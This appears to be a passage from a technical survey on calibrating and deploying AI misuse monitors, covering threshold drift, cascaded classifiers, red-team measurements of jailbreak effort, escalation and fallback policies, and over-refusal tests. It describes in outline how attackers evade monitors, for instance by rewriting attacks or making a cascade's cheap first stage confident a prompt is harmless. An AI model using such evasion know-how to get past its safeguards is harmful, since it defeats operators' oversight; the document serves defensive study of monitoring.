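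Calibration is hardest to check at the low probabilities that matter for a monitor. At a cost ratio of 1,000, the decision depends on whether the probability of harm is above or below 0.1%. Among 10,000 exchanges with that probability, an operator would expect to find 10 harmful ones, but the count could easily fall anywhere from 4 to 17 by chance. Reviewers would therefore have to label tens of thousands of exchanges near the threshold to check the probabilities that the cost rule relies on. Measuring the FPR at a proposed threshold takes far less work, because nearly all ordinary traffic is harmless and reviewers need to check only the exchanges that the monitor flags.

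## When traffic changes or users attack the monitor

A measured FPR or FNR predicts a monitor's future errors only if future exchanges resemble the ones in the sample. The umbrella guarantee and a threshold calculated from a cost ratio both depend on this assumption. The assumption can hold for one error rate and fail for the other, because the FPR depends only on harmless exchanges and the FNR only on harmful ones.

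If harmless users' habits change, the operator can draw a fresh sample and measure the FPR again. Attackers choose their requests to get past the monitor, which doesn't flag the ones that succeed, so the operator can measure the FNR only on attacks that somebody has already collected.

### From a calibration sample to production traffic

Cunningham and colleagues set two monitors to refuse 0.1% of WildChat, but in production the monitors refused only 0.073% and 0.038% of queries. A third monitor, the cascade of two external classifiers, refused 0.036%. Its second stage flagged 0.1% of WildChat when run alone, so the first stage, which clears about 90% of traffic, may account for some of the drop. These rates include correct refusals, so the false positive rates were lower.

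The refusal rate on WildChat was therefore 1.4 to 2.8 times the production rate. Users benefited from the lower production rate, but the thresholds were stricter than a 0.1% budget required, and stricter thresholds miss more attacks. In the two-normal example, lowering the FPR from 0.1% to 0.038% raises the miss rate from 54% to 64%.

A calibration sample can also underestimate the false positive rate (FPR), and by a much wider margin. In *Beyond AUROC*, Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues (2026) set thresholds to flag 5% of 200 prompts from Dolly, a curated collection of instructions, then applied them to harmless prompts from real users in ToxicChat. One detector, MTK, compares a prompt's activations with those of stored harmless and harmful examples. It flagged between 11.6% and 27.2% of the ToxicChat prompts, depending on the language model. A linear probe on Llama 2 flagged 19.8%. Sampling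 error can't explain these increases, because calibrating on 200 prompts gives the FPR a standard deviation of only about 1.5 percentage points.

Real conversations are a better sample for setting thresholds than curated prompts, but the resulting thresholds can still flag too many messages in different traffic. Thresholds set on WildChat flagged two to nearly four times the intended share of messages in LMSYS, the other chat collection.

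The best sample is the operator's own traffic. In a shadow deployment, the monitor scores live exchanges and records what it would have flagged, but blocks nothing. Cunningham and colleagues measured their final monitor's 0.05% flag rate this way, from 1 December 2025 to 1 January 2026. At that rate, a million exchanges give about 500 flags, enough to measure the flag rate to within about 9% of its value. Reviewers can then read the flagged exchanges to count the false alarms.

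A shadow deployment doesn't show how people react to the monitor. Once the monitor blocks responses, a user may rephrase a harmless question and trigger it again, and attackers start to learn which requests fail. One month of traffic may also be unrepresentative. For example, students probably ask fewer chemistry questions over the winter holidays.

### Recalibrating the threshold

Error rates can change even when users send the same prompts. A probe depends on one model's activations, so an update to that model can move all of the probe's scores. In *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, Shire and Kim (2026) kept probes and their thresholds fixed while they replaced the underlying model. They tested 18 combinations of public model updates and datasets, each with a threshold set for a 1% FPR. The FPR at least doubled in ten and fell by at least half in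 one. The largest rise was from 1.01% to 15.12%.

AUROC changed by at most 0.0058 across the 18 cases. Adding the same amount to every score does not change the ranking, so AUROC stays the same, but it pushes some harmless exchanges over a fixed threshold. If harmless scores follow a normal distribution, a shift of 1.3 standard deviations raises the FPR from 1% to 15%.

An operator who checks only AUROC after an update will therefore miss most of these failures. In wider tests across model layers, an AUROC-based rule caught 1.9% of the cases in which the FPR had doubled or halved. Shire and Kim caught 91.8% with a check that estimates the new FPR from the mean and standard deviation of the scores on stored harmless prompts. The check also correctly cleared 89.8% of the cases in which the FPR had not changed that much.

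To repair the monitor, the operator runs the stored harmless prompts through the updated model and chooses a new threshold from their scores, which requires no new labels. In the first nine of the 18 cases, this brought the average FPR back to between 0.96 and 1.02 times its target. The stored prompts need protection from contamination, because when Shire and Kim contaminated 1% of a 1,000-prompt set with harmful prompts, the recalibrated monitor flagged at most 1.7% of harmful prompts.

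Recalibrating to a fixed flag rate on live traffic is riskier, because that traffic includes attacks. Suppose an operator in the two-normal example regularly resets the threshold to flag 0.1% of all traffic. If attacks rise from 0.01% to 0.2% of traffic, they take up more of the permitted flags, and the threshold rises. The monitor then misses 66% of attacks instead of 54%. A cap on the FPR, measured on reviewed harmless exchanges, avoids this problem.

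Resetting the threshold helps only if the scores still separate harmful exchanges from harmless ones. *Confidently Wrong* (2026) found both cases among detectors for prompt injection, which is text that tries to hijack an AI system. One detector missed 98.3% and 99.3% of attacks on two test sets, even with thresholds reset to a 1% FPR on each set's own harmless documents. A language model acting as a judge still separated the two classes but had its old threshold in the wrong place, so recalibration could fix it.

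### Long prompts and conversations

The same distinction explains much of what Kramár and colleagues found when they tested their Gemini probes on very long prompts and multi-turn conversations. They chose the thresholds using data that included short prompts and malicious conversations, but no very long prompts or harmless conversations. The harmless conversations in the test were about security and resembled attacks that develop gradually.

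The last column of the table estimates how well each probe separated the two classes. It gives the distance between the class means, in standard deviations, that would produce both error rates if the scores were normally distributed with equal variances. On short prompts, the distance was between 3.4 and 3.8 for all three probes.

| Probe | Test format | False alarms | Misses | Separation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
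| Mean of linear scores | Very long prompts | 0.5% | 99.13% | 0.2 |
| Mean of linear scores | Conversations | 8.20% | 63.32% | 1.1 |
| Highest moving average of linear scores | Very long prompts | 13.55% | 1.73% | 3.2 |
| Highest moving average of linear scores | Conversations | 75.41% | 5.41% | 0.9 |
| Highest attention-weighted average in a ten-token window | Very long prompts | 1.23% | 3.03% | 4.1 |
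| Highest attention-weighted average in a ten-token window | Conversations | 11.48% | 26.25% | 1.8 |

The mean probe missed 13.69% of short attacks, and on long prompts it could barely separate attacks from harmless prompts, so lowering its threshold would mostly have added false alarms. The moving-average probe still separated the two quite well on long prompts, where its main problem was the threshold. Assuming normally distributed scores, raising that threshold for long prompts until the probe flagged 1% of harmless ones would have made it miss about 19% of long attacks.

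On conversations, the two linear probes had about equally poor separation. One missed most attacks and the other flagged three-quarters of harmless conversations, but this difference comes mostly from where their thresholds happened to fall. The task was hard partly because the harmless conversations were hard negatives. Both probes had a separation of more than 2 against short hard negatives, though, so the conversation format seems to have made the task harder still.

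The conversation results are also imprecise. Every false-alarm rate in that test is a multiple of 1/61, which suggests that the test included only 61 harmless conversations. If so, the 75.41% rate represents 46 false alarms, and the true rate could plausibly be between about 63% and 85%.

Training on the new format can help. An attention probe trained without long prompts missed 87.88% of long attacks, while one trained with them missed 1.34%. But the false-alarm rate on long prompts rose from zero to 1.17%, and training cost 22 times as much. The windowed attention probe got most of this benefit when trained only on short prompts. No classifier in the study, including the external ones, was best on every test set.

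An operator could also set a separate threshold for each format, but each would need its own calibration sample. The study's test set had 812 harmless long prompts. A sample of that size could support the umbrella guarantee for a 1% cap, which requires 299 examples, but not for a 0.1% cap, which requires 2,995.

### Technical vocabulary

A change of subject can matter as much as a change of format, especially for probes that mostly detect keywords. *Segment-Level Coherence for Robust Harmful Intent Probing in LLMs* attributes this reliance on keywords partly to training methods that let a few high-scoring tokens determine the verdict.

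The paper's alternative trains the probe on the average of the eight highest-scoring 16-token windows, so several passages have to support judging an exchange harmful. It also penalizes spikes in the scores of harmless training exchanges. Compared with strong streaming probes, this method raised detection at a fixed 1% FPR by 35.55%. That figure is probably in percentage points, because the paper also reports a 16.80% gain in another measure, which is the difference between 65.35% and 82.15%.

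The researchers set the threshold to give a 1% FPR on each test set's own harmless examples, so the gain shows better separation, not a more stable threshold. The choice of harmless examples made a large difference. With the same chemical attacks in both tests, the new probe on Llama 3.1 scored 87.6% when the harmless examples were random WildChat messages, but 68.0% when they were about chemistry. These scores average detection over FPRs from 0.1% to 10%, with equal weight for each tenfold range.

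The new method did not eliminate the reliance on keywords. The researchers put dangerous-sounding terms into 448 innocent prompts, such as crossword clues and spelling corrections. All the probes and a fine-tuned language model did worse on these than on the main tests. Long professional conversations full of technical terms also caused false alarms. For an operator with many scientific users, an FPR measured on general chat traffic is a poor guide to how often the monitor will interrupt their work.

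### Why attacks have no fixed miss rate

A miss rate is an average over a particular set of attacks, and attackers can change that set. The windowed attention probe missed 8.58% of short attacks and 42.46% of attacks that another model had rewritten. If 90% of attacks are short and 10% are rewritten, the overall miss rate is about 12%. Reversing those proportions raises it to about 39% with the same probe and threshold. Attackers have an incentive to switch to whatever works, so the overall miss rate tends to rise after deployment.

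The rate for one type of attack can also vary. When Kramár and colleagues used an automated system to improve their attacking model's instructions, the success rate of a single attempt rose from 20% to 26%. More effort or a better attacking model might have raised it further. A published FNR therefore depends on how hard the testers tried as well as how good the monitor is.

When harmless traffic shifts, most of the new errors show up as flags, so the operator can correct the threshold. But a new attack that gets through may leave no trace until someone reports it, and everyone who learns of it can use it in the meantime.

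### What red-teaming measures

Because of these problems, developers often report how much effort it takes to find a working attack. Cunningham and colleagues mainly measure high-risk vulnerabilities per thousand red-team queries, because the amount of red-teaming differed greatly between their systems. They give no confidence intervals. The intervals in the table assume that vulnerabilities are found independently and at a constant rate.

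| Monitor | High-risk vulnerabilities | Red-team queries | Vulnerabilities per thousand queries | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 13 | 695,000 | 0.019 | 0.010 to 0.032 |
| One classifier for the whole exchange | 2 | 226,000 | 0.009 | 0.001 to 0.032 |
| Cascade of two external classifiers | 5 | 569,000 | 0.009 | 0.003 to 0.021 |
| Cascade that starts with a probe | 1 | 198,000 | 0.005 | 0.0001 to 0.028 |

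The final monitor has the lowest rate, but one more discovery would have doubled it. If it were as vulnerable as the oldest monitor, a rate this low or lower would still occur about 15% of the time. The real uncertainty is larger because one person's queries are not independent.

The researchers also changed the conditions between tests. For the two cascades, they replaced four of the eight target questions, gave red-teamers sample questions with grading criteria, and raised the top reward to $35,000. These changes probably made the red-teamers more effective, in which case the table understates the improvement.

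Hours to discovery are easier to interpret but depend even more on whose hours are counted. The one vulnerability found in the final monitor took its discoverer 30 hours, but all the red-teamers together spent an estimated 1,736 hours on that monitor. An average over successful attacks leaves out everyone who tried and failed, so it understates the effort a typical attacker should expect to need.

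It can also overstate the effort that an expert needs. In the paid programme, no single attack on the cascade of external classifiers got detailed answers to all eight questions. Experts outside the programme did find universal jailbreaks for the cascade, though Cunningham and colleagues say this took substantial effort and automated tools.

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, also measures how long it takes to jailbreak them. *State of Jailbreaks*, by Davies, who leads the institute's red team, reports that finding a universal jailbreak took about five hours for biological misuse but ten minutes for other harmful content. Over six months, the time rose from ten minutes to seven hours for some models. UKTN (2025) reports that the institute found a roughly 40-fold increase overall, with every system still vulnerable. The Star's *Inside the British lab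 hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) reports that the team more recently took about six hours to get hacking tips from OpenAI's newest ChatGPT model.

Cost is another possible measure. FAR.AI, a research organisation, estimated what an attacker would have to spend to get reliable help with chemical, biological or cyber attacks from four models. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) reports that the safeguards on Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro could each be broken for under $300, while those on Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol withstood attack under the same conditions. Like the institute's times, these results cover all of a model's safeguards, including its training to refuse, so they don't show how much a probe contributes.

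### What a miss budget can promise

A worst-case budget, the strongest promise an operator could make, caps the miss rate for every possible attack. One successful attack disproves this claim, but no operator can support it by testing, because a better attacker might succeed where every tested attack failed. The UK institute has broken every system it tested, which is a good reason not to make the claim.

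An operator can make a narrower worst-case claim about the attacks it already knows. For the windowed attention probe, the worst-case miss rate would be 42%, its rate on rewritten attacks, since an attacker who knows the results will choose that type. An average can hide a weak spot like this. A monitor that catches 99% of attacks in eleven families and 10% in a twelfth has an average detection rate of about 92%, but it catches only 10% of attacks from someone who uses the twelfth.

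Per-category budgets set a separate cap for each attack family or kind of harm. Tehabsim and colleagues tested twelve attack families and found large gaps between them after recalibrating the thresholds on real-user prompts. Some families had a high AUROC but a low detection rate. Changing the detectors' reference examples to catch more of one family could reduce detection of others, so an operator should retest every category after fixing one.

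Supporting a 1% cap on misses takes at least 299 held-out attacks per family, or about 3,600 for twelve families. Each cap would still have up to a 5% chance of failing, and the chance that at least one of the twelve fails could be as high as 60%. Keeping that overall chance to 5% would take 546 attacks per family, or about 6,600 in total, with no misses among them. The guarantee would still cover only new attacks drawn from the same twelve families in the same way.

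Separate budgets for different harms are easier to justify because the consequences differ so much. Davies's figures of five hours for biological misuse and ten minutes for other content suggest that developers already put more effort into preventing the worst harms.

With a time-limited budget, the operator commits to making a working attack take a certain amount of effort to find, which leaves time to notice and respond. Red-teaming measures this effort, but the risk also depends on the number of attackers. If vulnerabilities turn up at a constant rate of one per 1,736 hours of work, as in the test of Anthropic's final monitor, one attacker who works for 30 hours has about a 1.7% chance of finding one. With a hundred such attackers, the chance that at least one of them finds one is 82%.

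The promise also depends on whether anyone acts on the flags. When Cunningham and colleagues counted red-team queries, they included only users who had more than 5% of their queries refused. That is at least 100 times the 0.05% flag rate on production traffic. An attacker who behaved like these red-teamers would therefore stand out if the operator could link the queries to one person. If nobody reviews repeated flags, a 30-hour delay only postpones the attacker's first success.

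For a monitor that protects against serious misuse, the most defensible miss budget combines a cap on misses for each category of known attack with a target for the minimum time or cost of finding a new one. The caps can show whether an update has made the monitor worse at detecting attacks it used to catch. The target needs a date and a description of the testers, because better attack tools can make it obsolete even if the monitor doesn't change. It also needs a limit on how long the operator can take to fix a vulnerability, because an attack that takes 30 hours to find leaves the system exposed for three weeks if the fix takes that long.

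## What a flag triggers: blocking, escalation and fallback

A flag can trigger a refusal, send the exchange to a second classifier, hand the request to a less capable model or put the exchange in a reviewer's queue. A false alarm does a different amount of harm in each case, so the same probe needs a different threshold for each action. Most of the thresholds so far are based on the assumption that a flagged user gets a refusal.

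If a miss is as bad as 1,000 needless refusals, then under the cost rule the system should refuse when the probability of harm exceeds about 0.1%. If a flag only triggers a check that is a hundredth as bad as a needless refusal, the threshold falls to about 0.001%. McKenzie and colleagues likewise suggest using their probes, which were too weak to justify acting on users directly, as a first filter at an FPR of 20% to 40%, where detection is much higher. The second stage would still have to check a fifth or more of all harmless traffic, so this makes sense only if each check uses few resources.

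### Pass, escalate or block

A monitor with a second check has three options for each exchange. Let p be the probability of harm and c_check the cost of the check, and assume for now that the check is always right. The expected costs are then

- p × c_FN for passing the exchange,
- c_check for escalating it, and
- (1 − p) × c_FP for blocking it.

Escalating has a lower expected loss than passing when the probability of harm, p, is above c_check/c_FN, and a lower expected loss than blocking when p is below 1 − c_check/c_FP. If the loss is 1 for a false alarm, 1,000 for a miss and 0.01 for a check, the monitor should escalate whenever p is between 0.001% and 99%. This band replaces the single threshold of 0.1% between passing and blocking.

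The range of harm probabilities for which escalation is best narrows as the loss assigned to a check increases. At a loss of 0.5, the range is 0.05% to 50%. A check with a greater loss than a false alarm is never worthwhile, because blocking the exchange would incur a smaller loss even if the exchange were certainly harmless.

Doctors face the same choice between doing nothing, testing and treating. In *The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (1980), Pauker and Kassirer derived a "testing" threshold and a "test-treatment" threshold. Chow (1970) gave a similar rule for classifiers that may decline to answer. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) points out that following Chow's rule requires knowing only which side of each threshold the probability is on, not its exact value. A probe's scores can therefore be badly calibrated in the middle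 of the band without affecting any decision.

### When the second check makes mistakes

Real checks are imperfect. Let D be the share of harmful exchanges that the check detects and F the share of harmless ones that it wrongly flags. Escalating then costs

c_check + p(1 − D)c_FN + (1 − p)F c_FP.

Böttcher and Felder (2025), in *Determining the Optimal Sequence of Multiple Tests*, give the resulting thresholds for medical tests. In the notation used here, the monitor should pass an exchange if p is below

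(F c_FP + c_check) / (F c_FP + D c_FN)

and block it without a check if p is above

[(1 − F)c_FP − c_check] / [(1 − F)c_FP + (1 − D)c_FN].

The table applies these formulas with the same three costs.

| Misses by the check | False alarms by the check | Pass below | Block above |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 0.001% | 99% |
| 0.1% | 1% | 0.002% | 49% |
| 1% | 1% | 0.002% | 8.9% |
| 10% | 1% | 0.002% | 0.97% |
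| 50% | 1% | 0.004% | 0.2% |

The lower threshold hardly moves, but the upper one falls sharply. If an exchange has a 5% chance of being harmful and the check misses 10% of harmful exchanges, escalating leaves a 0.5% chance of a miss, with an expected cost of 5, while blocking the exchange outright costs at most 1. When misses are very costly, a fallible check should not be able to overrule strong evidence from the probe.

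Even an imperfect check can help a lot. The next table uses the two-normal example again, with a prevalence of 0.01%. It assumes the imperfect check misses 10% of harmful exchanges, flags 1% of harmless ones and makes its errors independently of the probe's score. All figures in the table are per million exchanges.

| Monitor | False alarms | Misses | Checks | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probe alone, best single threshold | 11,700 | 23 | 0 | 34,900 |
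| Imperfect check on all traffic, no probe | 10,000 | 10 | 1,000,000 | 30,000 |
| Probe with imperfect check | 2,800 | 7 | 158,000 | 11,500 |
| Probe with perfect check | 0 | 1 | 232,000 | 3,500 |

Together, the probe and the imperfect check wrongly flag fewer harmless exchanges and miss fewer harmful ones than either does alone. The probe clears most of the harmless exchanges that the check would have wrongly flagged, and it blocks about half of the harmful ones directly, so the check can't miss them.

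### How errors combine in a cascade

Many cascades have no upper threshold, so the first stage can only pass an exchange or escalate it, and the system blocks the exchange only if a later stage also flags it. Medical researchers call this the AND rule. Fanshawe, Nicholson and colleagues (2024), in *A review of methods for the analysis of diagnostic tests*, note that its main weakness is that a patient whom the first test wrongly clears never gets the second. A cascade therefore can't have a lower miss rate than its first stage. If the first stage misses 8% of harmful exchanges and the second misses 10% of those it receives, the cascade misses 17.2%.

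Cunningham, Peng and colleagues warn in *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use* that an attacker can bypass the strong classifier by making the weak first stage confident that a prompt is harmless. Good results on a fixed set of attacks don't rule this out, because those attacks weren't designed to fool the first stage.

False alarms shrink under the AND rule, since a harmless exchange has to fool both stages. If the stages flag shares F₁ and F₂ of harmless exchanges and their errors are independent, the cascade flags F₁ × F₂. With F₁ at 5% and F₂ at 0.1%, that is only 0.005%. If the errors have a correlation ρ, the rate becomes

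F₁F₂ + ρ√[F₁(1 − F₁)F₂(1 − F₂)].

A correlation of just 0.1 between the two stages' false positives raises the cascade's FPR from 0.005% to 0.074%, about three-quarters of the second stage's own 0.1%. Such a correlation is plausible because both stages may flag a toxicologist's question for the same reason. An operator should therefore measure the cascade's FPR directly instead of multiplying the two rates.

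Correlation has the opposite effect on misses. If the first stage alone would miss 8% of harmful exchanges and the second alone would miss 10%, the cascade misses 17.2% when their errors are independent, but only 10% when the second stage's misses include all of the first's. The ideal cascade under the AND rule therefore has stages that wrongly flag different harmless exchanges but miss the same harmful ones.

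The order of the stages doesn't affect the verdicts under the AND rule, but it does affect the cost. Böttcher and Felder show that it helps to put a test first if it is cheap and returns few positive results, because the second test then runs less often. Cunningham, Peng and colleagues express the computing cost as

cost of first stage + f × cost of second stage,

where f is the share of harmless exchanges that the first stage escalates. A probe costs almost nothing to run, so nearly the whole bill depends on f.

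Jitkrittum, Gupta and colleagues (2023) show in *When Does Confidence-Based Cascade Deferral Suffice?* that the best rule is to escalate an exchange when the second model is more likely to be right than the first by more than a margin set by the compute it uses. Escalating the exchanges the first stage is least sure about gives the same result if the second model is equally reliable on every input. The results can differ if the second model is a specialist, the labels are noisy or the traffic has changed since training. For example, a second stage trained only on biology may add nothing to an uncertain verdict about malware.

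McKenzie and colleagues' rule of escalating the exchanges closest to the median score suits their balanced test data. In ordinary traffic, though, almost every exchange near the median is harmless, so the rule would send the second stage the exchanges that least need review. An operator would instead have to escalate exchanges in a band around the scores where harm becomes plausible.

### Anthropic's production monitor

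Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers++ system uses a cascade in which the probe keeps its influence after escalation. If the probe's score passes a threshold, the system escalates the exchange to an external classifier fine-tuned from Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller model than the Claude Sonnet 4.5 it guards. The final score is a weighted sum of the two scores before the logistic function:

z_final = 0.55 × z_probe + 0.45 × z_classifier.

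If the final threshold were zero, an exchange with a probe score of 3 would get through only if its classifier score were below about −3.7. An attack with a classifier score of −1, which leans slightly toward harmless, would still be blocked if its probe score were above about 0.8. The weighted sum therefore acts partly like an upper threshold on the probe score, because only a very low classifier score can offset a very high probe score.

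Cunningham and colleagues report that, in the month-long shadow deployment, the probe escalated about 5.5% of traffic and the whole system flagged 0.05%. The second stage therefore cleared about 99% of what it received.

The first stage can use such a low threshold because escalation doesn't interrupt the user. In the two-normal example, raising the permitted FPR from 0.05% to 5.5% cuts misses from 61% to about 8%. This shows how much detection a first stage can gain when its false alarms do little harm, though the figures don't describe Anthropic's probe.

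The probe-based cascade uses about one-fortieth of the compute of Anthropic's earlier monitor, a single external classifier that read every exchange. Much of the saving comes from a lighter first stage and less escalation. The first stage of Anthropic's previous cascade used about a third as much compute as its second and escalated about 10% of traffic, so the total was 0.33 + 0.10, or 0.43 times the compute of running the second stage on everything. Replacing that first stage with a probe that needs almost no compute and escalating 5.5% cuts the figure to about 0.055, which matches the eightfold reduction Cunningham and colleagues report. About a factor of three in the overall saving came from a newer second-stage model and more efficient software rather than from cascading. Anthropic estimates that the cascade uses about 1% of the compute needed to serve Claude Opus 4.0.

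OpenAI also uses two stages. According to Cunningham and colleagues, the first detects the topic of a conversation, such as biology, and sends sensitive topics to a classifier that uses more compute. Anthropic's probe instead checks for harmful exchanges from the start. A topic filter escalates every biology student's conversations about the subject, which is tolerable if the second stage is accurate and uses little enough compute. The filter may also be harder to evade, because an attacker has to hide the whole subject.

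### Do the two stages make different mistakes?

Cunningham and colleagues tested combinations of classifiers on the red-team exchanges they had used to compare training losses, again at a 0.1% refusal rate on WildChat. Combining the probe with the Haiku-based classifier let through fewer attacks than either did alone. It also did better than combining two external classifiers, although the second external classifier took far more compute to run than the probe. This is probably because, as noted earlier, the probe's scores are less correlated with a text classifier's than two text classifiers' scores are with each other.

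The researchers chose each combination's weights using the same attacks they tested it on, which inflates the results. The effect is probably small, because equal weights worked almost as well when combining the probe with the Haiku-based classifier.

A bigger limitation is that all of these exchanges were attempted attacks. They show that the two classifiers tend to miss different attacks, which is valuable when the system averages their scores. But false-alarm rates multiply only if the classifiers raise false alarms on different harmless exchanges, and data from attacks can't show whether they do. Cunningham and colleagues also don't report how many of the probe's extra flags on harmless scientific requests the second stage would have cleared.

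Cunningham, Peng and colleagues offer indirect evidence that a weaker first stage can reduce false alarms. On their fixed test set, a cascade sometimes did slightly better than its strongest classifier alone, even though the first stage could only remove exchanges from consideration. They think the classifiers' errors were uncorrelated, so a lenient first stage screened out many more of the strong classifier's false alarms than of its correct detections.

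Studies of language models used as graders are less encouraging. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that models tend to make the same mistakes, especially if they are accurate or share a developer or base architecture. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) also found that language-model judges share errors, and that the errors of more accurate judges were not necessarily more independent. The closest comparison to a cascade is in *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026), which paired language models with cheaper "decision models" to grade work against a rubric. The language models repeated nearly all of one decision model's confident errors, and cascades brought only small gains.

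None of these three studies tested probes on harmful content, and a probe uses different information from a text classifier. Still, the studies are a good reason not to assume that the two stages are independent just because the second is a larger or better model.

### The Gemini cascade

Google DeepMind's cascade passes prompts whose probe score falls below a lower threshold, flags those that score above an upper one, and sends the rest to a Gemini model with a classification prompt. Unlike Anthropic's system, it ignores the probe's score once the Gemini model has classified a prompt. Kramár and colleagues tested the cascade on requests about cyberattacks.

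The researchers start with the two thresholds at the extremes of the probe's scores, so that the language model judges every prompt in the validation data, and then move them inwards. At each step, they can save language-model calls by letting the probe pass more of the lowest-scoring prompts or flag more of the highest-scoring ones. They choose the option that adds the least weighted error per call saved, using the weights of 50, 5 and 2 described earlier. Some steps reduce the error because the probe is right where the language model is wrong. This produces a curve of the lowest error available for each number of language-model calls.

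An operator can reach a point between two settings on the curve by using one setting for a random share of prompts and the other for the rest. This randomization is never needed to get the lowest error. Kramár and colleagues prefer to avoid it because an attacker could resend a prompt until it got the more lenient setting.

Used alone, the selected probe had a weighted test error of 2.64%, and Gemini 2.5 Flash had 2.04%. The best cascade of the two had a lower error than either, and sending more prompts to Flash than that cascade did raised the error.

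| Test data | Selected probe | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| *False alarms* | | |
| Ordinary traffic, short prompts | 0.7% | 0.3% |
| Hard negatives, single prompts | 6.71% | 14.09% |
| Hard negatives, conversations | 11.48% | 19.67% |
| *Misses* | | |
| Very long attacks | 3.03% | 6.06% |
| Known jailbreaks | 2.41% | 8.74% |
| Attacks spread over a conversation | 26.25% | 13.51% |
| Attacks rewritten by another model | 42.46% | 20.65% |

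The probe was better on known jailbreaks and on harmless security questions, while Flash was better on ordinary traffic and on disguised or gradual attacks. This is evidence that their strengths differ on both harmless and harmful exchanges, but averages over whole test sets can't show how often both classifiers fail on the same prompt.

Cascades with Flash as the second stage had a lower error at every cost level than cascades with the more expensive Gemini 2.5 Pro, even though the researchers left Pro's extra reasoning out of its estimated cost.

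The size of the improvement is uncertain. The error bars are wide and overlap for most settings on the curve, so Kramár and colleagues advise caution about the ranking. The bars also leave out some uncertainty. The probe's bars reflect random variation from training 100 versions and keeping one, but not the limited size of the test set. For the cascade's bars, the researchers treat its error as an average of the probe's and Flash's, weighted by how many prompts each handles. That formula would put the cascade's error between the other two, so it can't account for the improvement.

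The cost is unclear too. Kramár and colleagues say in one place that the lowest-error setting defers 8% of prompts to Flash, and in another that it defers about 3%. They also say a cascade can beat Flash at about a fiftieth of its cost, which would mean deferring about 2% of prompts of average length. The 2% figure may describe a cheaper setting on the same curve. An operator budgeting for the second stage should measure the deferral share on its own traffic, since deferring 8% of prompts costs more than twice as much as deferring 3%.

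### Refusal, fallback, human review and steering

The operator has to decide what to do about an exchange that looks harmful. A milder action reduces the disruption from a false alarm, but it may also prevent less harm. The threshold depends on the ratio of that disruption to the harm prevented.

Refusal stops the most harm and leaves a harmless user with nothing. Fallback, which Claude Fable 5 uses, sends the request to a less capable model, so a harmless user still gets an answer. If a needless fallback costs a tenth as much as a needless refusal and prevents 90% of the harm, the best policy has three levels:

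| Probability of harm | Best action |
|---|---|
| Below 0.011% | Answer normally |
| 0.011% to 0.89% | Fall back to the weaker model |
| Above 0.89% | Refuse |

Without the fallback, the monitor would refuse everything above 0.1%. The fallback spares many harmless users a refusal and adds some protection to exchanges that the monitor would otherwise let through. But these benefits depend on the weaker model being much less useful to an attacker. If the fallback prevented only 5% of the harm, either answering or refusing would be better at every probability.

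Human review is expensive and too slow to decide whether a chatbot should send its next sentence. At three minutes per exchange, reviewing the 500 flags that Anthropic's monitor would raise per million exchanges would take 25 hours, and reviewing the 55,000 exchanges that its probe would escalate would take 2,750 hours. Review also intrudes on harmless users, even if the reviewer clears them, because a stranger reads their private conversations.

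Review makes more sense before a severe action, such as closing an account, than before refusing a single request. If wrongly closing an account is as bad as 200 needless refusals and a careful review is as burdensome as five, the burden of review is small by comparison. A monitor can refuse individual requests automatically and send an account to a reviewer only after repeated flags, when the evidence is stronger and the decision matters more.

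Steering changes the model's activations as it writes, for instance to push them away from a direction associated with harmful content. The user gets an altered answer instead of a refusal, and the system doesn't need a second model. However, a false alarm can make a harmless answer worse. If the answer is only subtly worse, the user may simply trust it, instead of rephrasing or complaining as they could after a refusal. The operator would then hear about fewer of its false alarms and could easily underestimate the harm they do. It would need to compare steered and unsteered answers to the same harmless requests before it could justify a lower threshold.

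## What false alarms cost: over-refusal and lost capability

The cost of a false alarm, c_FP, has so far been a number the operator chooses. In practice it combines three losses that researchers measure differently. When a system refuses a harmless request, the user gets no answer, and researchers count how often this happens. When a system steers the model's activations, the answer may be worse, so researchers compare test scores with and without steering. When a flag stops an AI agent partway through a long task, the user may also lose the work already done, so the useful measure is how many tasks the agent finishes.

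### Tests of over-refusal

Over-refusal means refusing harmless requests. *RefusalBench* (Weidener, Brkić and colleagues, 2026) traces tests for it back to XSTest, a set of 250 handwritten safe prompts that superficially resemble unsafe ones. OR-Bench extended the idea to 80,000 prompts. It found that, among 32 models, those with stronger safety behaviour also tended to refuse more harmless prompts.

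Researchers usually count evasive answers as well as flat refusals when they measure over-refusal. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026), for example, uses 962 prompts from OR-Bench and 214 from XSTest, adds direct and indirect refusals together, and averages the results from the two test sets.

Such a score doesn't estimate a production false-alarm rate, because the test prompts are ones that models tend to get wrong. Suppose a monitor flags 21% of tricky harmless requests and 0.02% of all other harmless requests. If one harmless request in 200 is tricky, the overall false-alarm rate is about 0.12%, and five-sixths of the false alarms affect people who make tricky requests.

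The score also mixes a monitor's errors with refusals that come from the model's own training. In *Locating and Steering Refusal Beyond Attention*, Bosco and Srinivasan (2026) tested a probe that flagged 21% of the harmless prompts in OR-Bench's hard set. A system that refused everything the probe flagged had an over-refusal rate of 47.5%, so more than half of those refusals were on prompts the probe had let through.

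Easy test sets have the opposite problem. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) reports that a linear probe flagged almost nothing on seven standard benchmarks, which mostly test mathematics, coding and general knowledge. The probe also raised fewer false alarms than guardrail models (external classifiers sold or released for general use) such as IBM's Granite Guardian. This is good evidence that a probe can avoid flagging most ordinary work, but few of the benchmark questions resemble a request for help with a weapon.

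*BioFirewall* (2026) describes a screening system for AI agents that plan genome edits. The system refused none of 288 legitimate research plans, which puts the 95% upper bound on its false-refusal rate at 1.03%. Getting the bound below 1% would have taken at least 299 plans with no refusals, the same minimum that the umbrella algorithm requires. But the plans were variations on fixed templates, not independent samples of real research. The developers also found and fixed two ways that differently worded plans could trigger false refusals.

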